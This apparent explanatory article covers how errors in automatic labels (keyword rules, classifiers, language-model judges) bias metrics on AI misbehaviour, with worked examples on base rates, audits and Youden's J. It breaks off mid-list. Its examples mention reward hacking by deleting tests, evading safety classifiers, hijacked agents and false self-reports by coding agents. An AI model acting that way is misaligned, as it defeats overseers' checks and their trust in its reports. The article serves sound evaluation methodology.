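# How errors in automatic behaviour labels affect evaluation metrics

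## Behaviour labels, their errors and the metrics built on them

A behaviour label is a short statement about a record of what an AI system did, for example "the model refused this request" or "this transcript contains reward hacking" (earning a good score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task). AI developers and outside evaluators count such labels to report how often a model misbehaves, to compare models, and to test tools for detecting misbehaviour. A person can read and label a few hundred transcripts, but labelling a hundred thousand this way is usually impractical. The labels then come from an *annotator*, which is a rule, a trained model or a pipeline of several steps that assigns them automatically.

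Annotators miss some cases of a behaviour and report others that are not there, and these mistakes carry over into any metric computed from the labels. An annotator's accuracy is a poor guide to how much they distort the metric. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that annotation errors can bias a later analysis even when apparent accuracy is high. This happens most easily when the behaviour is rare, as serious misbehaviour usually is.

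### How annotators produce labels

The cheapest way to label behaviour is to search for keywords. For refusals, an evaluator can search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *PL-Guard* (2026), a study of safety filters for language models, uses such a rule and describes it as cheap and deterministic but brittle, since it can count caveats and hedged answers as partial refusals.

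Rules can also label behaviour from the structure of a log. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave language models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on about 15% of calls, then audited the rules that labelled the resulting traces. One rule counts a result as verified if the model sends the calculator an expression it has already sent. A model stuck in a loop also repeats its calls, so the rule wrongly counts the repetition as verification. It also misses cases where a model explains why a result must be wrong but does not recompute it.

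A trained classifier learns the label from examples instead. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a small language model on a million triplets of question, candidate answer and reference answer, then uses it to mark answers as correct or incorrect. Its errors work the same way as errors in behaviour labels, though correctness is not a behaviour in the usual sense, and error rates can differ between the models being evaluated. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the classifier gave the right mark to 99.8% of the answers from EuroLLM-9B, but to only 83.0% of those from the smaller EuroLLM-1.7B.

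Many recent studies skip the training and give a general-purpose language model a written rubric. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. A cheap model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On the "reality distortion potential" scale, for instance, "severe" covers an assistant that confirms delusional beliefs. The method needs no labelled training data, but it is sensitive to choices that look minor. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompt wording or the model could move results by 12 to 85 percentage points on the business texts it studied.

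Pipelines often mix these methods. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a language model at programming problems and labelled each for reward hacking. A language model judged 136,900 of them. A rule labelled the remaining 36,661 as free of reward hacking because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged.

The annotator also needs a unit to label. Sharma and colleagues label whole conversations. Anthropic reports a rate over completions, of which one conversation can contain many. Its documentation for the model Claude Opus 5 says that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, label single steps, using a language model to read a failed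 run and mark the step where the error entered. Mixing units can make a calculation unreliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a language model that checks customer-facing agents, cautions that its correction is only illustrative because it combines a detection rate measured over patterns of defects with a defect rate measured over turns.

Whether an annotator's label is wrong depends on how the behaviour is defined. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test, but the run still fails because another test detects the bug. Jiang and colleagues count this as reward hacking under their definition of an attempted shortcut, but not under their stricter definition of a successful exploit. The *true label* is the one that carefully applying the chosen definition would give. Evaluators approximate it by human review, but reviewers can disagree. When two people independently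 reviewed 40 of the traces that Adeniji and colleagues collected, they disagreed on 10 about whether the model had verified its result.

### Two uses for the same labels

The more familiar use of behaviour labels is to estimate how often a model shows a behaviour, by dividing the number of flagged cases by the total. Sometimes that rate is the main result, as with the 0.076% of conversations in which Sharma and colleagues report severe reality distortion potential. Other evaluations use the labels to calculate a different metric. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Counting runs labelled as cheating as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR regards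 neither figure as robust. The gap comes from how the labelled runs were scored, not from labelling errors, but it shows how much a metric can depend on which runs are labelled.

The labels can also be used to evaluate a *detector*, which is a separate classifier. Jiang and colleagues test a detector that reads the coding model's internal states, and they score it on how well it separates the attempts that the annotator labelled as reward hacking from the rest. A wrong label can lower the score of a detector that was right, or raise the score of one that makes the same mistake. The confidence intervals in *HACKTRACE* cover variation between programming problems but hold the labels fixed, so they do not include label error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that people supplied the reference labels for only 15 of the 54 code directories in one of its benchmarks. A model calibrated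 on human scores supplied the other 39, so for most of that benchmark the results measure agreement with a model.

### A worked example

If 200 of 10,000 transcripts truly show some behaviour, the *base rate*, or true share, is 2%. The annotator's *sensitivity* (or recall) is the share of those 200 transcripts that it flags, here 85%. Its *specificity* is the share of the other 9,800 that it leaves unflagged, here 97%. Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that look for misbehaviour, use the complements instead, which for this annotator are a miss rate of 15% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

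| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 170 (correct) | 30 (missed detections) | 200 |
| Behaviour absent | 294 (spurious detections) | 9,506 (correct) | 9,800 |
| Total | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

The annotator labels 170 + 9,506 = 9,676 transcripts correctly, or about 97%. But it flags 464 transcripts, so an evaluator who reports the flagged share will publish a rate of 4.64%, more than twice the true 2%. The reported rate is too high because the 3% error rate applies to 9,800 transcripts and gives 294 false detections, while the 15% error rate applies to only 200 and gives 30 missed cases.

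*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that truly show the behaviour, here 170 out of 464, or 37%, so most flagged transcripts are false alarms. Accuracy barely reflects this. An annotator that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be right on 98% of these transcripts, more than the real annotator.

The verification rule that Adeniji and colleagues audited shows the same pattern on a small scale. The rule and the reviewer agreed on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%. But the reviewer found genuine verification in only 6 traces. The rule caught 4 of those, missed 2, and wrongly flagged 12 others, so only 4 of its 16 flags were right. A rule that never reported verification would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 traces. The reviewer picked the traces by hand, so none of these figures describes the whole collection. Similarly, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent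 Coding Systems* (2026), a language model agreed with a human on 87.3% of the episodes that both had judged for deceptive reasoning. The model labelled 35.4% of 491 episodes deceptive, while the human labelled 24.0% of a random sample of 150 deceptive. Sampling error may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

Precision depends on both the annotator and how common the behaviour is in the data. If 20% of the 10,000 transcripts showed the behaviour, the same annotator would catch 1,700 cases and wrongly flag 240 other transcripts, for a precision of 88% and a reported rate of 19.4%, close to the true rate. Precision falls quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that ranks attacked runs above harmless ones fairly well. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of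 them, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for each true one.

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the base rate in this way, because each is calculated from only one row of the table. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0.82 for this annotator, 1 for a perfect one, and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the behaviour, including the one that never flags. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J, or the equivalent "balanced accuracy" (the average of sensitivity and specificity), for choosing between annotators when the aim is to compare models.

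### Why the errors do not average out

People who train classifiers often tolerate a lot of label noise, with some reason. Suppose the annotator's errors are *class-conditional*, meaning that their probability depends only on the true label. If the annotator flags 85% of transcripts that contain the behaviour and 3% of those that don't, it flags a given transcript with probability 0.03 + 0.82p, where p is the probability, given the transcript's content, that the behaviour is present. This rises steadily with p, so a classifier that learns it well from enough examples will rank transcripts as it would have after training on clean labels. Individual errors push the classifier in different directions and largely cancel.

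An evaluation has no such learning step. Its result is the share of positive labels, so all 294 spurious detections raise it, and the 30 missed ones offset only a small part of the increase. Collecting more transcripts doesn't correct this. With 10,000 transcripts, the sampling uncertainty around 4.64% is about 0.4 percentage points in each direction. A million transcripts would make the estimate much more precise, but it would still be too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the share of positive labels is an unbiased estimate of the true rate only for a perfect judge, though it is also unbiased if the two kinds of error happen to be equally numerous.

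Noise in training labels can be harmful. If the annotator mislabels a recognisable type of transcript, a classifier can learn that mistake. If the same annotator also labels the test set, the evaluation will count the repeated mistake as correct.

### Value, difference and order

How much the errors matter depends on what the evaluator needs the metric to preserve. The most demanding requirement is to preserve its *value*. Sharma and colleagues need this when they multiply their 0.076% by an assumed hundred million daily conversations to estimate about 76,000 severe cases a day. They report that over 95% of their annotator's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. That is reassuring about the scale as a whole, but it leaves room for confusion between "moderate" and "severe". Because the rate is so low, false detections in fewer than one conversation in a thousand would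 be enough to produce the entire figure.

Often the evaluator cares more about the difference between two models. Suppose a second model shows the behaviour in 4% of its transcripts, and the annotator is exactly as reliable on them. It flags 340 true cases and 288 false ones, which together make up 6.28% of the transcripts. The measured gap between the models is 1.64 percentage points, which is the true gap of 2 points multiplied by J. Collot and colleagues show that this relationship holds in general when the annotator has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. Both measured rates are much too high, while the gap is too small by a known factor.

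An annotator that shrinks differences less can still give a worse estimate of the rate. Collot and colleagues tested two annotators on 1,000 cases with a base rate of 8.3%. The first has a J of 0.61 and the second 0.49, so the first shrinks differences less, and they prefer it. But by their counts, the first flags 19.6% of the cases and the second 11.6%. The second would therefore be better for someone who wanted only the rate and couldn't correct it, because its figure is closer to the base rate.

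Ranking the models correctly demands the least of the annotator. If its error rates are the same for every model, any J above zero preserves the order, apart from sampling noise. The order can change under *differential error*, where the chance of a mistake also depends on which model wrote the transcript. Suppose the second model has a true rate of 3%, and the annotator's specificity on its transcripts is 0.99 instead of 0.97. The annotator then flags 3.52% of them, against 4.64% for the first model, so the second model looks better although it misbehaves more. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, documents a reversal of this kind with labels for correct answers. On the knowledge test MMLU, a pattern-matching rule ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, while human graders and a language model both ranked it below. The report attributes this to formatting,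 because models present their answers differently (in bold, in italics or in a box) and the rule could not reliably read every style.

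## Measuring how often the annotator is wrong

The running example assumes that the annotator's sensitivity and specificity are known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate them with an audit, in which people label some of the same transcripts and the evaluator compares their labels with the annotator's. The transcripts with both labels are the *calibration sample*. The evaluator can later use the same sample to correct the measured rate, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), so a badly designed audit distorts both the estimates of sensitivity and specificity and the corrected rate.

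Guessing the direction of an annotator's errors can't replace measuring it, because the direction can differ between models. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared language models as judges of other models' answers. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. With one prompt, Fanar missed about twenty violations for every acceptable answer it wrongly flagged.

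### Preparing and labelling the sample

The audit starts with a written definition. Camuffo and colleagues advise researchers to specify the concept first and attach concrete examples to each label. They warn that without these, a language model may label by surface features such as fluent or promotional wording. For reward hacking, the definition has to state whether a failed attempt counts. The reviewers and the annotator need the same definition, because otherwise the audit partly measures how their definitions differ.

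The annotator should stay fixed from this point on. If the evaluator keeps adjusting the annotator's prompt until its labels match the audit labels, the estimated error rates will be lower than the actual rates on new transcripts. For this reason, Collot and colleagues ask for a separate labelled set for tuning a decision threshold.

Reviewers should then label without seeing the annotator's output, because people tend to accept the labels they are shown. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers assign themes to 200 quotations from community conversations in New York, with a majority of five people deciding each label. They scored GPT-4's labels against the crowdworkers' labels by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number between 0 and 1. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against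 people who had seen its suggestions. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. The suggestions didn't make the work faster.

These themes were open to interpretation, and the crowdworkers were not specialists, so the effect may be weaker for a clear-cut behaviour. But *The LLM Effect* (2024) found it in expert reviewers too, whose agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions. An evaluator can avoid the problem by removing the flags and shuffling flagged and unflagged transcripts together, so that reviewers can't infer the annotator's label from the order.

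At least two people should label each transcript independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The evaluator should keep the original labels, which show how reliable the labellers are, as well as the settled ones.

Measuring the annotator's error rate also requires a rule for counting missing labels. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar's safety filter disproportionately blocked it from judging the violating answers. Suppose an annotator returns no label for 20% of true cases and flags 85% of the rest. If the missing labels are excluded, its sensitivity is 0.85, even though it found only 68% of the true cases.

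### Choosing which transcripts to label

The simplest design is a random sample. In the running example, 500 random transcripts would contain about 10 with the behaviour and 490 without it. If the annotator caught 9 of the 10, its estimated sensitivity would be 0.90, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.98 (using the Wilson formula, which suits small samples). Narrowing this interval to about ten percentage points either side would take around 50 true cases, and therefore some 2,500 transcripts.

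Specificity looks better determined. With 15 spurious detections among the 490, the estimate is 0.97, with an interval of 0.95 to 0.98. Even so, the full collection would contain 490 spurious detections if specificity were 0.95, but 196 if it were 0.98.

The alternative is to stratify by the annotator's label, for example by reviewing 100 of the 464 flagged transcripts and 400 of the 9,536 unflagged ones. A typical result would be 37 true cases among the 100 flagged transcripts reviewed and 1 among the 400 unflagged. Pooling these counts without weighting them gives a sensitivity of 37/38, or 97%, which is too high because the sample includes 22% of the flagged transcripts but only 4% of the unflagged ones.

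The evaluator has to reweight each group to its full size. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the calculation for document searches, where "recall" means sensitivity:

sensitivity = (F × p) / (F × p + U × m)

Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, p is the share of reviewed flagged transcripts that show the behaviour, and m is the same share among reviewed unflagged transcripts. Each reviewed flagged transcript represents 4.64 transcripts, and each reviewed unflagged one represents 23.84. The 37 correctly flagged transcripts therefore represent about 172 and the single miss represents about 24, which gives a sensitivity of 0.88. Pooling also distorts specificity, which is 86% before reweighting and 97% after.

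The estimated number of misses is the least reliable figure. With 30 misses among 9,536 unflagged transcripts, a sample of 400 will contain 1.3 on average, and more than a quarter of such samples will contain none. The table treats the number of correct flags (170) as known, which would require reviewing every flagged transcript. The intervals come from applying Webber's recommended method to this example.

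| Misses found in 400 | Estimated misses in 9,536 | Estimated sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| 3 | 72 | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.89 |

Whether the annotator looks perfect or mediocre depends on one or two transcripts. Webber points out that this creates a perverse incentive, because people who audit their own system and report only the estimate can improve their chances of a perfect score by reviewing fewer items.

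When a sample contains no misses, the textbook confidence interval, which uses a normal approximation, puts sensitivity at exactly 1 with no uncertainty. For one team in a 2009 document-search competition, the interval ran from 0.49 to 1.07, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1. Webber's method instead uses the sample to draw many plausible pairs of values for the number of true cases in the two groups, and calculates the sensitivity for each pair. The middle 95% of these sensitivities form the interval. In his simulations of large collections with few relevant documents, these intervals contained the true value 95% of the time on average, compared with 86% for the normal approximation.

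With one miss found, stratifying by label gives an interval for sensitivity nearly as wide as the one from the random audit, because both designs rely on a few informative cases. Stratifying helps more with specificity, which the stratified audit would place between roughly 0.966 and 0.975. Webber found that assigning 80% of the reviews to the unflagged group, as in this example, gives close to the narrowest possible interval for sensitivity under a range of conditions, but makes the estimate of precision less certain.

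A better way to find misses is to divide the unflagged transcripts further, using some other sign of the behaviour. Suppose a keyword rule picks out 500 of them, and these contain 20 of the 30 misses. Reviewing 200 of the 500 would turn up about 8. The other 10 misses would still be among the remaining 9,036 transcripts, so the evaluator has to sample those too and give each miss found there a much larger weight. The evaluator should not hand-pick obvious examples and treat them as a random sample, because the annotator will probably catch those more often than subtle ones, and the audit will overstate the annotator's sensitivity.

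### Scores that move with the base rate

Most audits summarise their results in a single score, often accuracy, F1 or Cohen's kappa. All three depend on how common the behaviour is in the audited sample. This table applies the annotator of the running example to two collections of 10,000 transcripts:

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
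| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Youden's J | 0.82 | 0.82 |

F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged transcripts plus the number of true cases. It ignores the transcripts that the annotator rightly left unflagged. F1 rises here because precision rises from 37% to 88%.

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. At a base rate of 2%, the annotator flags 4.64% of transcripts and the reviewers mark 2%. If both assigned labels at random at these rates, they would both label the behaviour "present" in 0.0464 × 0.02 = 0.1% of transcripts and "absent" in 0.9536 × 0.98 = 93.5%, so they would agree on about 93.5%. They actually agree on 96.8%. Kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, which gives (0.9676 − 0.9355) / (1 − 0.9355) = 0.50. At a base rate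 of 20%, chance agreement is only 68.4%, and kappa is (0.946 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.83. Kappa is higher at 20% even though accuracy is lower and the annotator's error rates are identical.

Prevalence can affect kappa even more than this. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the agreements were "yes" and 1 was "no", and 0.77 when 27 were "yes" and 26 were "no". Kappa from a balanced validation set is therefore a poor predictor of kappa on data where the behaviour is rare.

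Even a high agreement score on the right data offers little reassurance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined statistical tests run on uncorrected judge scores. On rating-scale data, and for most agreement measures, the risk of reporting a difference that did not exist was highest around "almost perfect" agreement and returned to its intended level only when agreement exceeded 0.99. A likely reason is that scores with high agreement contain little random noise but can still have a small, consistent bias, which then looks like a real difference.

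Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the base rate, but they can change with the kind of transcript being labelled. An annotator that catches blatant reward hacking will have lower sensitivity on a model that hacks more subtly, which is one reason to audit the annotator separately on each model.

A single score can hide a large difference between an annotator's sensitivity and its specificity. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback is the behaviour to detect, these judges have high specificity and very low sensitivity.

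Accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Its J would be 0.21. A simple majority vote of the 14 judges still recognised only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and every judge missed the same quarter or so of it. The judges date from 2025 or earlier and the task was narrow, so these rates shouldn't be applied to newer models or to behaviour labels.

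### The case for Youden's J, and its limits

Collot and colleagues prefer J, or the equivalent balanced accuracy, because it does not depend on the base rate, does not change when "safe" replaces "unsafe" as the positive label, and weights both kinds of error equally. J also determines how much the annotator shrinks the measured difference between two models.

They support the argument with 100,000 simulated evaluations. Each had three judges with random error rates and five models that showed the behaviour in 1% to 50% of cases. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Selecting a judge by its balanced accuracy on a labelled sample found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

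The result is less general than it looks. The simulation gives each judge the same error rates on every model, which is the condition that makes J the right shrinkage factor. It also draws each judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate independently between 0 and 1, so half the simulated judges are worse than guessing. Real evaluators usually choose between annotators that are all fairly good, and the behaviour they measure is often much rarer than in most of the simulated models.

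When a behaviour is rare, an annotator with a higher J can be worse for comparing models. Suppose two models have true rates of 2% and 4%, and we have 10,000 transcripts from each. The annotator in the running example has a J of 0.82 and measures a gap of 1.64 percentage points, which is 5.1 times its standard error (the typical size of the random sampling error in the gap). An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.995 has a J of 0.695. It measures a smaller gap, 1.39 points, but this is 6.2 times its standard error because the annotator makes far fewer spurious detections, which add noise.

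J also does not measure the direction of the error. Swapping the annotator's sensitivity and specificity would leave J at 0.82 but raise the flagged share at a 2% base rate from 4.64% to 16.6%. Jain and colleagues tested several judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recognised 53.5% of invalid feedback and accepted 83.8% of valid feedback, for a J of 0.37. On data with 92.5% valid feedback, it would report 81% as valid. The judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and recognised 25% of invalid feedback has a J of only 0.21, but it would come closer to the true share, reporting 94%.

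Small differences in J may also be noise. In one example, Collot and colleagues prefer a judge with a J of 0.225 to one with 0.20. With 200 true cases in the sample, each value is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting J with an interval. In its results, one judge marking one model's answers to biology questions had a J of 0.09 with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than guessing.

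Collot and colleagues advise looking at the separate error rates alongside balanced accuracy. An audit report should at least give sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, the underlying counts and how the evaluator drew the sample. Readers can then calculate J, or any other score, for the base rate they care about.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these calculations treat the reviewers' labels as correct. When a behaviour is rare, even careful reviewers' mistakes can make a good annotator look poor. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of true cases and wrongly mark 1% of the others, and their mistakes are independent of the annotator's. In the running example, they would mark 180 true cases and 98 false ones. The annotator flags 85% of those true cases and 3% of the false ones, or about 156 of the 278. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 0.56, although its real sensitivity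 is 0.85.

The stratified audit has the same problem. Among 400 unflagged transcripts, the reviewers would find about one real miss and wrongly mark four others as misses. Webber's method does not protect against this because it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Webber warns that even a low false positive rate among reviewers can greatly inflate the estimated number of true cases.

Reviewer error also removes the main advantage of J, which is that it doesn't depend on the base rate. At a base rate of 20%, the same reviewers and annotator would give a measured sensitivity of 0.82 and a measured J of 0.76. At a base rate of 2%, measured J would be 0.53, although real J is 0.82 in both cases. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* also calculated that, with an imperfect reference, J varied with the base rate and was always too low, most noticeably when the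 behaviour was very rare or very common.

Mistakes that reviewers share with the annotator have the opposite effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a medical test that detects 80% of infections. When it is compared with a second test that misses half of all infections but errs independently, its measured sensitivity is still 80%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, its measured sensitivity rises to 96%. Similarly, if a reviewer and a language model both believe a coding agent's persuasive but false account of what it did, the audit would count their shared mistake as a correct label.

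Having several reviewers label each transcript independently can reduce the errors they don't share. If three reviewers have the error rates above, their majority label is wrong for about 0.03% of transcripts without the behaviour and about 3% of transcripts with it. The annotator's measured sensitivity then rises from 0.56 to 0.84. This works only if the reviewers err independently, and an ambiguous rubric or a misleading transcript can lead all three to make the same mistake.

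Labelling everything three times is expensive, so an evaluator might give a second review only to the transcripts that the first reviewer marked as positive. This removes most of the first reviewer's false positives, but the evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the negatives. Rechecking only the transcripts on which the reviewer and the annotator disagree biases the audit in the annotator's favour, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but can't correct mistakes they share.

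Repeated labels also allow the estimates to be corrected statistically. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* derives a correction for medical tests that depend on expert interpretation, using kappa between experts to measure their unreliability, and recommends that studies collect several readings of the same data. Another approach treats the true label as unknown and infers each annotator's error rate from how the annotators agree. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* applied this approach to five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on 623 patient samples. Treating one imperfect test, bacterial culture, as the truth had made the other tests look worse than they were. The best-fitting model allowed three similar tests to share errors, so this method also depends on an assumption about which annotators or tests make the same mistakes.

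Some disagreement comes from the behaviour's definition, and relabelling will not remove it. To estimate how much, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, give the annotator's instructions to two people who did not help create the reference labels. If these people also disagree with the reference, part of the annotator's error probably comes from the difficulty of the task. However, the formula for that part is rough. If the people and the annotator each err on 20% of items, it attributes half of the annotator's errors to the task and half to the annotator, whether or not they erred on the same items.

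Camuffo and colleagues advise against automatic labelling altogether where experts disagree about what the concept means. If only a few cases of a behaviour are disputed, the evaluator can calculate the error rates twice, counting those cases first as present and then as absent. If the 400 unflagged transcripts contained one clear miss and two disputed ones, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.70 with the disputed cases counted as present and 0.88 with them counted as absent, ignoring sampling error.

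## Identifying the kind of error

An audit gives an annotator's average sensitivity and specificity over the audited transcripts. Two annotators with the same averages can still distort a metric differently if one errs evenly across all transcripts and the other errs mostly on transcripts from one model or on long transcripts.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general formula for noisy labels. For a transcript x, the probability of a flag is

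P(flag) = (1 − m(x)) × p(x) + f(x) × (1 − p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the transcript shows the behaviour, m(x) is the probability that the annotator misses the behaviour when it is present, and f(x) is the probability that the annotator reports it when it is absent. The error models differ in what m and f can depend on.

| Kind of error | Probability of a miss | Probability of a spurious detection |
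|---|---|---|
| Uniform | e | e |
| Class-conditional | m | f |
| Differential | m for each model | f for each model |
| Case-dependent | m(x) | f(x) |

### Uniform and class-conditional error

Uniform error flips every label with the same probability. Filling in missing labels at random causes this kind of error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, for example, Kohli (2026) assigned an effectively random label whenever a language model's reply was unreadable, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of judgements. With two possible labels, a random one is wrong half the time, so a pipeline that loses 4% of replies at random and fills the gaps this way adds a uniform error of 2%.

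If all errors are uniform, sensitivity equals specificity, and an audit can test this. In the running example, an audit of 2,500 random transcripts would find 7 or 8 misses among about 50 true cases (15%) and about 74 spurious detections among the other 2,450 (3%). A uniform error rate of 3.3% would produce seven or more misses in 50 cases less than 1% of the time. An audit of 500 transcripts would be too small, because it would contain only about 10 true cases. With that few cases, a uniform 3.3% error rate would produce at least one miss in more than a quarter of audits.

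In class-conditional error, m and f can differ but each is constant, as in the running example. A keyword rule for refusals may produce roughly this kind of error on a set of similar questions, if a steady share of refusals contains none of the listed phrases and a steady share of helpful answers contains one.

An audit can find evidence that the error rates vary, but it can't prove that they are constant. To look for variation, the evaluator can split the audited transcripts by model, length or topic and check whether the miss rate among true cases or the spurious detection rate among the rest differs between groups. The evaluator should choose the splits before seeing the results, since about one comparison in twenty will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

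### Errors that depend on the model or the transcript

Differential error means that the annotator's error rate differs between the models being evaluated. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions from source passages, with a false claim planted in the passages for each question. Each model then checked its own and the other models' answers against the original passages. GPT-5.4 caught 78.1% of the planted errors in its own answers, 81.6% in Grok's and 83.2% in Gemini's.

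This could reflect leniency towards its own answers or a difference in difficulty between the three sets of answers. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared the judges on the same answers, subtracting the average detection rate of the other two models from that of the model that wrote them. Across the three models, the difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 1.7), so they found little evidence that models are more likely than other models to overlook planted errors in their own answers. Unequal sensitivity would bias a comparison of the models whatever its cause.

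To detect differential error, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, which takes many labels. Suppose sensitivity is 0.85 on one model and 0.70 on another. With 50 true cases from each, the estimated difference would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, so the evaluator could easily fail to establish the real 15-point gap.

Errors can also depend on the transcript. Menon and colleagues expect more label noise on cases that are intrinsically hard. In the data from Selvam and Ghosh, the judges caught 84.6% of planted errors when the answer repeated only the false value, but 66.7% when it gave both the false and the original value. Among answers that had not adopted the planted claim, the judges flagged none of those that gave the original value, 34.6% of refusals, and 90.2% of those that reported conflicting evidence.

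Case-dependent error becomes differential error when models produce different mixtures of cases. Suppose an annotator catches 95% of blatant reward hacking and 45% of subtle reward hacking. Its sensitivity is 0.85 on a model whose hacks are 80% blatant and 0.65 on a model whose hacks are 40% blatant, even though it would label the same transcript the same way for either model. Selvam and Ghosh's data contain such a difference. Grok refused, or said the evidence was insufficient, in 24.7% of its answers, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.4, and all three judges' flags were less precise on Grok's answers.

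Comparing models within each type of case helps separate the two explanations. If the annotator's error rates are the same for both models on blatant hacks and on subtle ones, the mix of blatant and subtle hacks explains the overall gap. When labels apply to single steps, errors can also cluster within a transcript, which matters for metrics computed over steps.

Some transcripts may get labels that carry no information. Menon and colleagues require m(x) + f(x) to be below 1 for every case, because if the sum equals 1, a flag is equally likely whether or not the behaviour is present. Truncation can cause this. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested a pipeline that cut a model's reasoning to 4,000 characters before passing it to language-model judges, so the judges could not see the rest. Comparing sensitivity on short and long transcripts can reveal the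 problem.

### When the annotator uses a different definition

The high rate of apparent false alarms on refusals and reports of conflicting evidence has another explanation. Selvam and Ghosh's automatic labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted claim, while the judges had to flag any factual error. A reviewer examined 25 flags that the labels had counted as false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the answer contained a different factual error, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer, for instance, avoided the planted claim but credited the US securities regulator with an accounting rule that the sources attributed to another body. The reviewer looked at a selected sample, so the result doesn't give a general false alarm rate, but it shows that a difference in definitions can look like poor precision.

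An annotator can consistently and correctly apply its own definition of a behaviour and still mislabel the cases where that definition disagrees with the evaluator's. If the annotator flags every case of some type that the evaluator's definition excludes, f(x) is 1 for all of them. Running the annotator again and averaging its labels won't correct these errors, because it will give the same label each time.

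Young documents a large disagreement that may be of this kind. The study gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and selected 10,276 runs in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then labelled whether the written reasoning was "faithful", meaning that it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer:

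- A keyword rule with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found 74.4% of the traces faithful.
- A pipeline that used the same rule, then sent the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, found 82.6% faithful.
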